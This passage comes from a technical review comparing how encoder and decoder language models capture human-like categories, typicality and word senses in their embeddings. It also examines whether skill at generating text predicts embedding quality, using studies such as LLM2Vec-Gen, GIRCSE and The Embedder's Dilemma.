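Changing the prompt, the pooling method or the random starting points for k-means had little effect on the results. Larger models did no better in English, but did better when the researchers machine-translated the words into Spanish, German, Italian and Russian. Shani and colleagues think the smaller models had seen too little text in those languages. Size may therefore make no difference in English simply because the test words are common enough for small models to have learned them well.

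The figures for static embeddings need some caution, because a detailed table in the same paper gives scores far below 0.45 for every model it lists. The table also gives negative values for normalised mutual information, which can't be negative, so something in it is wrong or mislabelled. If its AMI column is right, BERT-large is still clearly ahead, averaging 0.21 over the three datasets, but the other two encoders, RoBERTa-large (0.14) and DeBERTa-large (0.13), are about level with a good decoder, Gemma 2 9B (0.14).

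Shani and colleagues also followed one decoder, OLMo-7B, through 57 stages of its training. Its best AMI rose from near zero to about 0.45 in the first 100,000 steps and improved slowly after that. Meanwhile, the layer with the best score moved from about the 28th to the 23rd. Next-token training therefore teaches a decoder human-like categories early on, and they end up several layers below the output, which is consistent with the tests of sentence embeddings from middle layers.

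### Typicality

People see some members of a category as more typical than others, which psychologists call typicality. For example, a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin. To test whether embeddings reflect this, Shani and colleagues computed the cosine between the embeddings of each item and its category name, such as "robin" and "bird", and correlated these cosines with people's typicality ratings. The table shows the rank correlations for static embeddings, followed by the average over the three datasets at the layer that was best for clustering.

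| Model | Rosch 1973 | Rosch 1975 | McCloskey and Glucksberg 1978 | Average at best clustering layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP text model (ViT-B/32) | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| Word2Vec | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.44 | (one layer only) |
| GloVe | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.35 | (one layer only) |
| BERT-large | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| DeBERTa-large | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| RoBERTa-large | 0.01 | 0.04 | −0.03 | 0.00 |
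| T5 Large | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.16 | −0.01 |
| GPT-2 Medium | −0.03 | 0.06 | −0.02 | 0.05 |

BERT's correlation is 0.38, compared with less than 0.15 for most decoders, and Shani and colleagues attribute the difference to training objectives. The other encoders don't fit this explanation. RoBERTa was also trained by masked language modelling, but its correlations are practically zero. Gemma 2 9B, a decoder, has higher correlations than both RoBERTa and DeBERTa on all three datasets. The fairest comparison in the table is probably between RoBERTa-large and GPT-2 Medium, an encoder and a decoder with 355 million parameters each, whose tokenizers split the test words into 2.3 pieces on average. Neither model's static embeddings show any sign of typicality.

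BERT's advantage also disappears at the layer where it clusters best. Shani and colleagues see this as a trade-off, with the layers that best separate categories losing the differences within them. That fits BERT and CLIP well, but DeBERTa improves at its best clustering layer and T5 stays about the same.

The 0.38 correlation is uncertain because it comes from only 48 items. The true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.6. The larger datasets give more reliable figures for BERT, 0.28 and 0.25.

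How words are split may also matter. BERT's tokenizer splits the test words into only 1.65 pieces on average, and Word2Vec and GloVe don't split words at all. When a tokenizer splits a word, the static embedding is an average over fragments that also occur in unrelated words. Shani and colleagues found no relation between token counts and their results, though Gemma 2, the best decoder family here, also averages 1.65 pieces. The first Gemma models split words equally little and did much worse, so word splitting can't be the whole explanation.

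The low correlations may also underestimate all the models. In the 48-item dataset, Shani and colleagues mark a correlation of 0.30 as statistically significant but not one of 0.28. That is the threshold for 48 items taken together, so they seem to have pooled the categories instead of computing a correlation within each one. Suppose a model orders the items in every category exactly as people do, but all the birds are closer to "bird" than any piece of furniture is to "furniture". If *k* categories differ like this, with no overlap between their cosines and a similar spread of ratings in each, the pooled correlation for a large number of items is only about

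$$\rho\approx\frac{1}{k}$$

The correlation would be 0.5 for two categories and 0.1 for ten, even though the model orders the items within each category perfectly. Real cosines overlap between categories, so the effect would be smaller, but averaging the correlations within categories would be a better test.

Models' predictions can also reflect typicality. *Do language models learn typicality judgments from text?* (2021) found that typicality had a moderate influence on how language models judged statements about categories. *Using Artificial Populations to Study Psychological Phenomena in Neural Models* (2023) used Rosch's 1975 rankings and measured the probability that a model gives to the category after reading about an item. In nearly all categories, this probability rose with typicality for both masked and causal models, which shows that decoders learn typicality even when their static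 embeddings don't reflect it. However, masked models were more certain about typical items, as people are, while causal models were less certain about them. This is better evidence of a real difference between the two families than the cosines are, although the models date from 2023 or earlier.

### Compression and meaning

Shani and colleagues' broadest claim is that language models compress concepts more efficiently than people do, at the cost of nuance. They score a way of grouping items by two quantities, the information needed to specify groups and the spread of the items within them:

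$$\mathcal{L}=I(X;C)+\beta D$$

$$I(X;C)=\log_2|X|-\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{c}|C_c|\log_2|C_c|,\qquad D=\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{c}\sum_{i\in c}\|e_i-\bar e_c\|^2$$

Here |*X*| is the number of items, |*C*ᶜ| is the number in cluster *c*, and *ē*ᶜ is the average of that cluster's vectors. A lower total is supposed to mean a better balance, and the main results use β = 1.

Picking one item out of eight takes log₂ 8 = 3 bits. If the items are split into two equal clusters, someone who already knows the cluster has to pick one out of four, which takes 2 bits, so the cluster provides 1 bit. If all eight items shared one cluster, the first term would be 0 and the spread would be at its largest, while if every item had its own cluster, the first term would be 3 bits and the spread 0.

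The k-means clusters scored lower than people's categories for every model and number of clusters that Shani and colleagues tried. BERT, CLIP and the older word vectors had less spread than the decoders at the same number of bits. The researchers conclude that models' concepts are more statistically efficient, while people keep "inefficient" concepts that support flexible reasoning.

The comparison with people can't support this conclusion, because k-means tries to minimise *D*, which is one of the score's two terms. *D* for people's categories also has to be calculated from a model's vectors, since the psychology studies collected ratings, not vectors. Suppose a model places robin, sparrow and penguin at 0, 1 and 10 on a line, and cod and trout at 11 and 12. People group the three birds together, which gives a *D* of 12.2. K-means puts the penguin with the fish, which gives a *D* of 0.5.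 Both groupings have one cluster of two items and one of three, so the first term is the same. The lower total shows only that k-means fits the model's vectors better than people's categories do, not how efficiently people store the concept of a bird.

Comparing encoders with decoders on this measure avoids that problem, since both use k-means, but *D* also depends on the scale of the vectors. Doubling the length of every vector quadruples *D* without changing any cosine. Unless researchers first put all the vectors on a common scale, a low score may only mean that a model's vectors are short or close together. Among 13 instruction-tuned decoders, the score also had no significant correlation with results on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge (*r* = −0.20).

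### Do understanding and generation need different mechanisms?

Shani and colleagues base this suggestion on the success of "representation-focused" models, but these models have little in common except that none was designed to write text. Word2Vec predicts a word from its neighbours or the neighbours from the word, GloVe fits counts of how often words occur together, and BERT fills in missing words. CLIP was trained contrastively on images and captions, and its text model has a causal mask, which makes attention one-way. CLIP has the highest typicality correlation of all on the 1973 data, so one-way attention evidently doesn't prevent a good score.

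One-way attention hardly matters in the test sentence, "This is a robin.", because the only context a decoder can't use is the full stop after "robin". It can matter a little more when a tokenizer splits a word into pieces, because a decoder's vector for the first piece can't draw on the rest. BERT's success here therefore probably has a different cause from the encoders' advantage on sentences.

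Much of the typicality gap is in the static embeddings, which may poorly represent a decoder's concepts. A decoder's input vectors only need to be useful to later layers. Its unembedding vectors should reflect meaning more directly because, by Wang's theorem, accurate prediction gives words with similar contexts similar unembedding vectors. BERT uses the same vectors for input and unembedding, whereas Llama 3 70B uses separate ones. GPT-2 also shares its vectors and still shows no typicality, so separate vectors can explain only part of the difference. The tests would be easy to repeat with unembedding vectors.

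The models also learned from different text. Shani and colleagues tried to allow for this by comparing the GPT, Pythia, Cerebras and T5 families, and report that encoders still did better. But T5 is the only one of these that isn't decoder-only, and it has both an encoder and a decoder. It learned from C4, a collection of web text, while Pythia and Cerebras-GPT learned from another collection, the Pile. The matched pairs that Weller and colleagues released would allow a much better comparison. Running the category and typicality tests on all six pairs would take little computing power and would show directly whether masked training gives more human-like concepts.

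The text a decoder generates can also show that it understands words. *Do Large Language Models Understand Word Senses?* (Meconi, Stirpe and colleagues, 2025) found that large language models explained the meaning of words in context with up to 98% accuracy. A model could hardly do this without representing the relevant sense somewhere. A decoder may therefore represent a concept even when comparing its static embeddings fails to reveal it.

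### Testing word meaning with probes

A probe is a small model trained to predict some property from a language model's vectors. Unlike cosine similarity, it can learn which directions in those vectors matter. *Learning to Look at the Other Side* used probes to compare BERT with two Llama models, Sheared-LLaMA 1.3B and Llama 2 7B, on five sets of word-meaning tasks.

In two of these, the probe had to predict human ratings. One set covers how concrete a word is in its sentence, from 1 to 7. The other covers how strongly people experience it in 11 ways, such as by sight or hearing. The unmodified Llama models did about as well as BERT on both, and size made little difference in either family. The probes read the last layer, which is often not a decoder's best, so the test may underestimate Llama.

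The results for verbs were more mixed. Llama matched BERT at recognising whether an action has a natural end, but was worse than the smaller BERT model at telling lasting actions from states. After contrastive training, Llama 2 beat both BERT models on both tasks. Adding two-way attention and masked training without the contrastive stage usually made the word vectors worse.

The last task is to judge whether a word has the same sense in two sentences. Sheared-LLaMA beat both BERT models only after contrastive training, and only when the probe received the cosine between the two word vectors. Here, training meant for sentences also made distances between word vectors more meaningful.

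A probe can sometimes learn a task even when the vectors contain little of the property being tested, so the researchers also trained probes on random labels and tested words outside their sentences. The concreteness and sensory results are good evidence that decoder vectors contain many of the properties people associate with words, and that probes can extract them about as easily as from BERT's vectors. These results are consistent with BERT's high scores on plain cosines, because vectors can contain this information without it being the main influence on their cosines.

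### The effect of embedding training on word vectors

*Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era* (Mahajan, Freestone and colleagues, 2025) compares 13 models on single words and on words in sentences. It reports that large language models do better on analogies, while older models often do better on sentences. But it counts every model above a billion parameters as a large language model and the rest as "classical", and each group mixes models trained for embedding with models that weren't.

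This matters most for the analogies. Given a pair such as "king" and "queen" and a third word "man", the model should produce a vector close to "woman":

$$f(\text{queen})-f(\text{king})+f(\text{man})\approx f(\text{woman})$$

With this method, two commercial embedding models, OpenAI's ADA-002 and Google's Gecko, got 41% and 40% of the analogies right. GloVe got 35%, Word2Vec 32% and Sentence-BERT 24%. The ordinary decoders did much worse, with 14% for LLaMA-2 and 2 to 5% for LLaMA-3, Mistral, OLMo and OpenELM. So the only large models that beat GloVe, Word2Vec and Sentence-BERT were the two built for embedding. Contrastive training doesn't guarantee that an encoder will do well, since SimCSE got only 2%. GloVe and Word2Vec had a slightly easier task, because their smaller vocabularies gave them fewer wrong answers to choose from.

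The models' similarity scores show a comparable division. Scores from ADA-002 and Gecko tended to agree, and both correlated highly with those from the much smaller Sentence-BERT. Scores from the LLaMA models and Mistral agreed closely with one another. Embedding training thus seems to shape how a model arranges words more than model size does.

Mahajan and colleagues had Claude write example sentences for 1,200 chosen words, then measured the angle between a word's vectors in different sentences. OLMo's vectors for different senses of a word are 63.6 degrees apart, which they take as a sign that it is especially good at telling senses apart. But its vectors also change a lot when a sentence is paraphrased and the word keeps its meaning. Subtracting the angle for paraphrases gives a fairer measure of how well a model separates senses.

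| Model | Different senses | Paraphrases | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimCSE | 54.6° | 25.0° | 29.6° |
| OpenELM 3B | 51.1° | 28.4° | 22.7° |
| Mistral | 58.6° | 37.5° | 21.1° |
| OLMo | 63.6° | 43.2° | 20.4° |
| Sentence-BERT | 46.3° | 26.1° | 20.3° |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 59.5° | 40.6° | 18.9° |
| LLaMA-3 8B | 55.6° | 39.2° | 16.4° |

SimCSE separates senses from paraphrases best, but Sentence-BERT, the other encoder, ranks in the middle of the decoders. One-way attention probably hurts the decoders here, because a paraphrase can move words from before the chosen word to after it, where they can't affect its embedding. The comparison also favours the encoders because they had contrastive training and the decoders did not. Mahajan and colleagues suggest that this training is one reason the older models handle changes such as antonym swaps so well.

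### Comparing choices instead of vectors

In *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) avoided having to choose which vectors to read by asking 77 open models questions, such as whether a lion is more like a giraffe or a banjo. The questions covered 128 objects from THINGS, a database of 1,854 everyday objects. In a similar task, more than 12,000 people had already made 4.7 million choices about these objects, each time picking the odd one out of three.

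Each model answered 35,000 of these questions. An algorithm then placed the objects in a 30-dimensional space so that the distances fitted the model's answers. By the researchers' estimate, this takes at least 128 × 30 × log₂ 128, or about 26,900 answers. To compare the result with a space built from people's choices, they rotated, shifted and resized it to fit as closely as possible, and calculated

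$$R^2=1-\frac{\text{squared distances left after fitting}}{\text{total variation in the human space}}$$

A score of 1 means that the two arrangements match exactly.

Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, had the largest effect, raising *R*² by about 0.13 in a statistical model that included all the factors. Wider layers and a longer maximum input also helped. Models with more parameters scored higher (*r* = 0.45), but parameter count had no clear effect once the other factors were included. Training on images as well as text lowered the score, though the test included few such models. The results for instruction tuning and layer width also held in a second test with 213 emotion words.

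| Model | Before instruction tuning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.14 | 0.46 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.18 | 0.44 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| T5 11B (Flan-T5 XXL after tuning) | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Falcon 7B | 0.18 | 0.10 |

Some of these jumps are so large that a change in concepts is unlikely to have caused them. Qwen2.5 7B had been trained on trillions of words before its instruction tuning, so it had surely already learned that lions are more like giraffes than banjos. Before tuning, it may simply have been bad at replying with the name of one item, as the prompt required. Studdiford and colleagues argue that giving people and models the same task makes the comparison fair, but the results then depend on both what a model has learned about objects and how well it follows instructions.

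The study can't show whether encoders are more human-like, because it includes no encoder-only models. T5 is the closest, since it was trained to fill in gaps and reads its input with two-way attention. Its original versions rank near the bottom, but they had no instruction tuning, so their low rank is weak evidence about the effect of masked training.

The most useful result for embeddings comes from FastText, a static word-embedding model that is tiny by comparison. Studdiford and colleagues compared its vectors with the human space directly, without any questions, and found notably high agreement. Much of what people know about which everyday objects belong together can be learned from the contexts in which words appear, without masked training or a large model. This is probably also why Word2Vec and GloVe did well in Shani and colleagues' tests.

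## Does skill at generating text predict embedding quality?

Larger and better-trained models tend to be better at both generating text and producing embeddings, so the two skills correlate across models of very different sizes. Among models of the same size, skill at generating text is a poor guide to embedding quality. Weak embeddings are also a poor guide to how well a model understands text, because a model can accurately describe how similar two texts are even when the cosine similarity between their embeddings doesn't reflect it.

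### From good generation to good embeddings

Scores on the retrieval benchmark BEIR rise predictably with model size, pre-training length and total computation, according to *Retrieval Capabilities of Large Language Models Scale with Pretraining FLOPs* (2025). Models that were better at in-context learning (picking up a task from examples in the prompt) were almost always better at retrieval too.

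A common cause could explain this. Suppose that writing skill *G* and embedding quality *E* both depend on scale *S*, plus other influences *u* and *v* that have nothing to do with scale or with each other. If *u* and *v* both have variance σ², then

$$G=S+u,\qquad E=S+v,\qquad \operatorname{corr}(G,E)=\frac{\operatorname{Var}(S)}{\operatorname{Var}(S)+\sigma^2}$$

If scale varies so much that Var(*S*) is nine times σ², the correlation is 0.9. Among models of the same scale, the correlation is zero, so we couldn't predict which of two models embeds better from which one writes better. Real models may have a stronger link than this, but only a comparison at equal scale can show it.

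The evidence at equal scale mostly suggests that skill at generating text does not predict embedding quality. In the Ettin pairs, the decoders are better at generative tasks, while the encoders are better at retrieval. *Reasoning Quality Matters* (2026) notes that training a decoder to produce a single embedding makes it lose its ability to write, although this training is what makes its vectors useful. Shani and colleagues also found no significant correlation between their compression score and MMLU, but the compression score doesn't test embedding quality.

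Chan, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the link more directly in *Do Reasoning Models Enhance Embedding Models?* They compared four models with versions further trained on mathematics through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In this method, a model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes successful attempts more likely. They then removed the causal mask from every model and gave them all the same contrastive training on 1.6 million examples. They also included one pair that differed by supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate written answers. Each cell below gives the starting model's score, then the score of the version with the extra training, averaged over three runs.

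| Starting model | Extra training | Multilingual MTEB | Code MTEB | BRIGHT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | reinforcement | 51.25 / 51.27 | 57.41 / 57.53 | 14.05 / 13.99 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | reinforcement | 54.73 / 54.54 | 58.98 / 58.72 | 17.71 / 17.89 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | long reinforcement | 46.19 / 46.25 | 45.47 / 45.87 | 9.02 / 9.47 |
| Qwen3-4B | reinforcement | 59.85 / 59.79 | 63.90 / 64.57 | 18.10 / 18.17 |
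| Qwen3-0.6B-Base | supervised fine-tuning | 53.50 / 41.47 | 55.29 / 56.28 | 13.06 / 13.71 |

Reinforcement learning never changed a score by more than 0.7 points, even on BRIGHT's reasoning queries. The two largest gains on code are several times the variation between runs, so Chan and colleagues aren't quite right to call the paired models statistically identical, but gains this small hardly matter. By comparison, training all the weights of the DeepSeek pair instead of a small added set raised the scores by about 4 points.

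However, the reasoning models in this experiment didn't write out any reasoning before producing an embedding. Each embedding came from a single pass over the input, while reinforcement learning improves the steps that a model writes before it answers. The result is good evidence that learning to write better solutions doesn't improve a model's embeddings of text it only reads. The experiment didn't test whether written reasoning could help if it contributed to the embedding.

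The DeepSeek model had already been trained to imitate a larger model's reasoning, so it isn't really a base model. It reasons much better in writing than Qwen2.5-1.5B, but after the same contrastive training it scores 8.5 points lower on multilingual MTEB and gets about half Qwen's score on BRIGHT. The reasoning training may not be the cause of the lower scores, because the model also started from a version of Qwen2.5 specialised in mathematics.

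### What the extra training changes inside a model

To find out why the scores stayed level, Chan and colleagues compared paired models' hidden states on the same tokens, mostly from written solutions to math problems. Reinforcement learning left the overall arrangement of the vectors largely unchanged, so tokens that were far apart in one model were generally far apart in the other. A linear classifier trained on one model's vectors to sort news stories by topic also worked well on the other's.

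It did change which tokens were closest together. For each token, the researchers listed the *k* nearest tokens in each model and computed the overlap of the two lists, *A* and *B*:

$$J=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

With lists of ten, the overlap averaged 0.48 for the DeepSeek pair, so the two models shared about six or seven of each token's closest neighbours. After contrastive training the overlap was almost the same, at 0.47. Two models can therefore differ in roughly a third of each token's closest neighbours and still get the same benchmark scores.

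Chan and colleagues also checked whether each number in one model's vectors corresponded to a single number in the other's. Their measure is 1 for a perfect one-to-one match and close to 0 if each number corresponds to a mixture of many. It was 0.95 and 0.99 for the two small Qwen2.5 pairs. It was only 0.16 for the DeepSeek pair after its long reinforcement training, but contrastive training raised it to 0.86. The researchers call this change "manifold realignment" and connect it with the equal scores.

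This part of the explanation is weak. Rotating all of a model's vectors together would ruin the one-to-one match without changing any cosine. The Qwen3-4B pair also moved the other way, from 0.81 to 0.59, and its benchmark scores stayed level too. The preserved overall arrangement is a better explanation. Chan and colleagues think reinforcement learning mostly changes the path a model takes through its existing representations and leaves them roughly where they were.

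The pair with supervised fine-tuning looks very different, but one pair is weak evidence. The fine-tuned model, Qwen3-0.6B, scored 12 points lower than its base model on multilingual MTEB. The two models differ by everything Alibaba did after pre-training, so the loss can't be traced to one change. The three runs repeated only the contrastive training, so their close agreement doesn't show what another round of supervised fine-tuning would do. The fine-tuned model also gained a point on code and 0.65 on BRIGHT, so its representations can't have become worse in general.

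The geometry doesn't answer the question either, because the main comparison for supervised fine-tuning used a different pair, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and the DeepSeek model made from it. Those two shared only about one neighbour in ten. The pair that lost 12 points had a high one-to-one match after contrastive training, 0.92 on general-knowledge questions, so a close match on this measure doesn't guarantee similar scores.

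### From weak embeddings to weak understanding

If generative models' weak embeddings reflected a poor understanding of text, these models should also do badly when they answer embedding tasks in words. *The Embedder's Dilemma* (El Assadi, Muennighoff and Lee, 2026) compared ten generative models with 26 embedding models on the same 37 tasks. The generative models had not been trained to produce embeddings and answered in text. The embedding models had 118 million to 14 billion parameters, and many were adapted from decoder models.

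| Type of task | Gemini 3.1 Pro, answering in text | Best embedding model |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval (6 tasks) | 64.5 | 56.0 (Octen-8B) |
| Clustering (9) | 66.6 | 66.7 (SFR-Embedding-2) |
| STS (10) | 88.5 | 88.8 (Qwen3-Embedding-4B) |
| Pair classification (4) | 83.2 | 87.1 (KaLM-Gemma3-12B) |
| Classification (8) | 85.2 | 90.8 (SFR-Embedding-2) |
| Average of the five types | 77.6 | 77.2 (Octen-8B) |

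The best generative model and the best embedding model are effectively tied overall. The embedding models' lead in classification is statistically clear. Gemini's lead in retrieval is less certain, because it is based on six tasks and could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 16.8 points.

The similarity tasks are the most direct test of the inference. A generative model reads two sentences and writes a similarity rating, such as 3.8, which is used in place of the cosine similarity between their vectors. The weakest of the ten models, MiniMax-M2.7, scored 81.0, while LLaMA-2 7B's ordinary last-token vectors scored 31.88 on similar datasets. El Assadi and colleagues didn't extract vectors from their ten models, so this comparison is between different models, and LLaMA-2 is much older.

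A generative model can judge in words how similar two sentences are, even if the cosine similarity between its hidden states doesn't reflect this. It reads both sentences together when making the judgment, while an embedding model has to represent each one separately.

Some embedding scores are low because the embeddings are compared by cosine similarity, which is the same in both directions. One of the pair-classification tasks tests entailment, which has a direction. "A dog is asleep on the sofa" implies "A dog is asleep", but not the other way round. Gemini scored 95.4 on this task, and the best embedding model scored 85.7. Of the 26 embedding models, 17 scored exactly 84.8, including some that differ greatly on the other tasks, so 84.8 is probably what a model gets by giving every pair the same answer. A decoder could understand both sentences and still score badly here because a cosine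 can't show which sentence implies the other.

A low score can also come from the way researchers run a model. *Let LLMs Speak Embedding Languages* (Tsai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) collects leaderboard results in which the adapted decoders E5-Mistral and GritLM scored 84.3 and 83.0 on STS. El Assadi and colleagues report 49.8 and 55.1 for the same two models, although nine of their ten STS datasets also appear in the leaderboard results. GritLM scored only 6.1 on their retrieval tasks. The most likely reason for these low scores is a mistake in the pooling, the attention mask or the prompt, which makes them a poor guide to GritLM's understanding.

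Answers in text can mislead in the same way. For clustering, a generative model was given about 1,000 documents in one prompt and had to list a group for each. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored only 21.7 on this task, but 85.1 on similarity and 82.9 on classification. It probably failed to handle the long list, since it can clearly process individual texts well.

### How fair the comparison is

The two kinds of model also had different information to work with. In classification, the embedding models could copy the labels of the training examples closest to each test text, while the generative models had only a task description and the label names. This matters most when there are many labels with fine distinctions. One dataset sorts questions to a bank into 77 types. Its label for "How do I locate my card?" is the arrival of a new card, but Gemini chose a lost or stolen card, which is a reasonable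 reading. A similar labelled example, such as "Where is my card?", would have pointed to the correct label.

El Assadi and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Flash five labelled examples and saw no improvement. Its accuracy on the banking questions fell from 83% to 17%. They doubt that more examples would help, but five examples can't cover the 77 banking labels, so this test is weak evidence for that. They also note that the leading embedding models had trained on data similar to these tasks. The classification gap therefore reflects that training at least as much as a difference in understanding.

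The generative models did better at retrieval. Each collection had only 82 to 415 documents, so a whole collection fitted into the prompt and the model could read it together with the question. Gemini's biggest lead, 92 to 72, was on French questions about specific passages, where reading both together should help most. It scored lower, 14.5 to 23.2, on matching legal cases to statutes because it returned too many loosely related provisions.

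Long reasoning wasn't the main source of the retrieval lead. Gemini 3 Flash did better on all six tasks when the researchers reduced its reasoning. Of six models from several families, four did as well or better with less reasoning or none, while two, both from the Qwen family, did worse.

In a large collection, an embedding model has to shortlist documents before a generative model can read them together with the question. When Qwen3-Embedding-8B made the shortlist, having a generative model reorder it raised the BRIGHT score from 22.3 to 35.1. On BEIR, which has more ordinary searches, the same step lowered the score from 63.1 to 58.9, so reading the question and documents together does not always improve on good embeddings.

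Despite the tie in quality, one pass through the 37 tasks cost about 1,400 times as much with Gemini 3.1 Pro ($154) as with Octen-8B ($0.11). Under other assumptions about prices and hardware, the ratio ranged from 338 to 2,424. The difference in cost is a good reason to keep using embeddings for search and clustering, but it doesn't show which model understands text better.

### Turning generation into embeddings

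If a model can express its understanding in words but not in its raw vectors, it might help to base the embedding on what the model would write. BehnamGhader, Adlakha and colleagues (2026), in *LLM2VEC-GEN*, do this without generating the text each time. The method works as follows:

1. A decoder answers 160,000 questions.
2. A teacher, the same decoder converted by LLM2Vec without labelled pairs, embeds each answer.
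3. The researchers add ten special tokens after each question and train them, along with two small networks, so that their averaged output matches the embedding of the answer.
4. The same training makes the decoder able to reproduce the answer from the special tokens' output.

The decoder's own weights never change. If *e* is the teacher's embedding of the answer, *ê* the embedding computed from the question, *P* the special tokens' output and *r* the answer, the loss is

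$$\mathcal{L}=\|e-\hat e\|^2-\sum_j\log p(r_j\mid P,r_1,\dots,r_{j-1})$$

After training, the model produces an embedding of the likely answer in one pass over the question. For a question about where polar bears live, the words closest to the special tokens' hidden states include "Arctic", "ice" and "snow", none of which is in the question.

| Decoder | English MTEB, teacher | English MTEB, LLM2Vec-Gen | BRIGHT, teacher | BRIGHT, LLM2Vec-Gen |
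|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 54.8 | 58.6 | 14.0 | 15.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 56.8 | 60.6 | 15.7 | 18.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 56.8 | 61.9 | 14.9 | 20.2 |

Across 11 decoders from three families, the method scored 1.1 to 5.1 points higher than its teacher on MTEB. For Qwen3-8B, clustering scores rose by 9 points and similarity scores by 7, but ordinary retrieval scores rose by less than 1. LLM2Vec trained with labelled pairs still scores higher, at 65.7. The gain on BRIGHT grows with the size of the decoder, as would be expected if the embedding draws on the model's ability to answer. By contrast, the embeddings of the reasoning models in the matched pairs did not draw on that ability.

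Better answers didn't produce better embeddings, though. On a smaller set of ten tasks, Qwen3-4B scored 67.9 when it learned from its own answers, 67.4 with answers from the larger Qwen3-8B and 67.1 with answers from Gemini 3 Flash. The differences are small, but BehnamGhader and colleagues suggest that a model can compress its own answers more easily. The main ablations don't include a version trained to match the teacher's embedding of the question, which would show how much of the gain comes from the answers and how much from the extra training.

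BehnamGhader and colleagues tested the two skills separately by removing one half of the loss at a time. When they trained the tokens only to let the decoder reproduce its answer, the embedding score fell from 67.9 to 43.1. When they trained the tokens only to match the teacher's embedding, the score stayed at 67.5, but the decoder could no longer turn the tokens into sensible text. On 100 test questions from each of three datasets, a judge model accepted at most 1% of the results, compared with over 80% for the full method. A vector can therefore be good for either text generation or cosine similarity without being good for the other.

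One of the failures also shows that an embedding may contain much less information than the model can put into words. The test question was which fight song belongs to the university whose main campus is in Lawrence, Kansas. Qwen3-4B's written answer correctly identified the University of Kansas, although it got the song's title wrong. When the researchers decoded the model's embedding of the same question, they got a passage about the mascot of the University of Florida, so the embedding had kept little more than the general subject.

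Tsai and colleagues' method, GIRCSE, does generate something before making the embedding, but not ordinary text. At each step the model computes a probability for every word in the vocabulary. Instead of choosing one word, it averages all their static embeddings, weighted by those probabilities, and feeds the result back in as the next token:

$$d_k=\sum_i s_{k,i}\,e_i$$

Here *s* is the probability of word *i* at step *k*, and *e* is that word's static embedding. If "hard" and "difficult" each have a probability of 0.5, the next input is halfway between their vectors. Because the model never has to choose a single word, contrastive training can adjust the whole process. The output embedding is the average of the final hidden states of the generated tokens. Training applies a contrastive loss after every step and adds a penalty if a step does worse than the one before.

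With 200,000 training examples, GIRCSE scored 67.83 on the English MTEB with Mistral-7B. Ordinary contrastive training on the same data scored 66.32 with the causal mask and 66.96 without it. The gain was larger with a seven-billion-parameter Qwen decoder, where GIRCSE scored 67.67 and the better of the two contrastive versions scored 64.97. The models generated five tokens per text in training, but their embeddings kept improving when they generated 10 or 20.

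Generating extra tokens doesn't improve embeddings without the right training. When Tsai and colleagues had ordinary contrastive models generate more tokens, performance stayed level or fell. For the sentence "Why is it so hard to track down this card?", an untrained model prompted to represent the emotion produced mostly words like "why", "how" and "this". After training, the likely words at later steps included "frustrating" and "struggle". The gain may come partly from extra computation, since each generated token gives the model another pass through its layers. The result is therefore evidence that step-by-step generation can improve an embedding, but not that models that generate better text also produce better embeddings.

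*Reasoning Quality Matters* describes a third approach, in which the model reasons in readable text. This approach first restores an embedding model's ability to write. The model then writes out its reasoning and embeds it together with the input. Reinforcement learning rewards the model for both relevant reasoning and a good embedding. Writing skill does affect the result here, because the model embeds the reasoning it writes.

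### What a valid inference would need

By Wang's argument, two models could write identical text and still get very different scores from their raw vectors. So we can't infer a model's raw cosine similarities from its output without a further assumption. Inferring how its embeddings will perform after contrastive training is more reasonable, because that training adjusts the cosines directly.

To test whether skill at generating text predicts embedding quality, researchers would need many decoders with the same number of parameters and the same pre-training text that differ in how well they generate text. They would give them all the same contrastive training and check whether the decoders that generate better text also produce better embeddings. They would also have to specify which skill they were measuring, since solving equations, following instructions and predicting the next word of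 a news story are different skills. A skill is most likely to predict embedding quality if it depends on the distinctions that the embedding task tests. The four reinforcement-trained pairs come closest to this design, but they cover only one kind of improvement.

Concluding that a model with weak embeddings also has weak understanding would require several tests of the same model on the same sentences. Researchers could compare the raw cosines with people's similarity ratings, train a linear map on the frozen vectors to predict those ratings, and ask the model to rate the similarity in words. If only the cosines did badly, the problem would be the use of raw cosine to compare the vectors. If the linear map also failed but the model's written ratings were good, the model would be working out the similarity only when it read the two sentences together. Weak understanding would be the likely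 explanation only if all three tests failed and the model had shown on easier sentences that it could follow the instructions.
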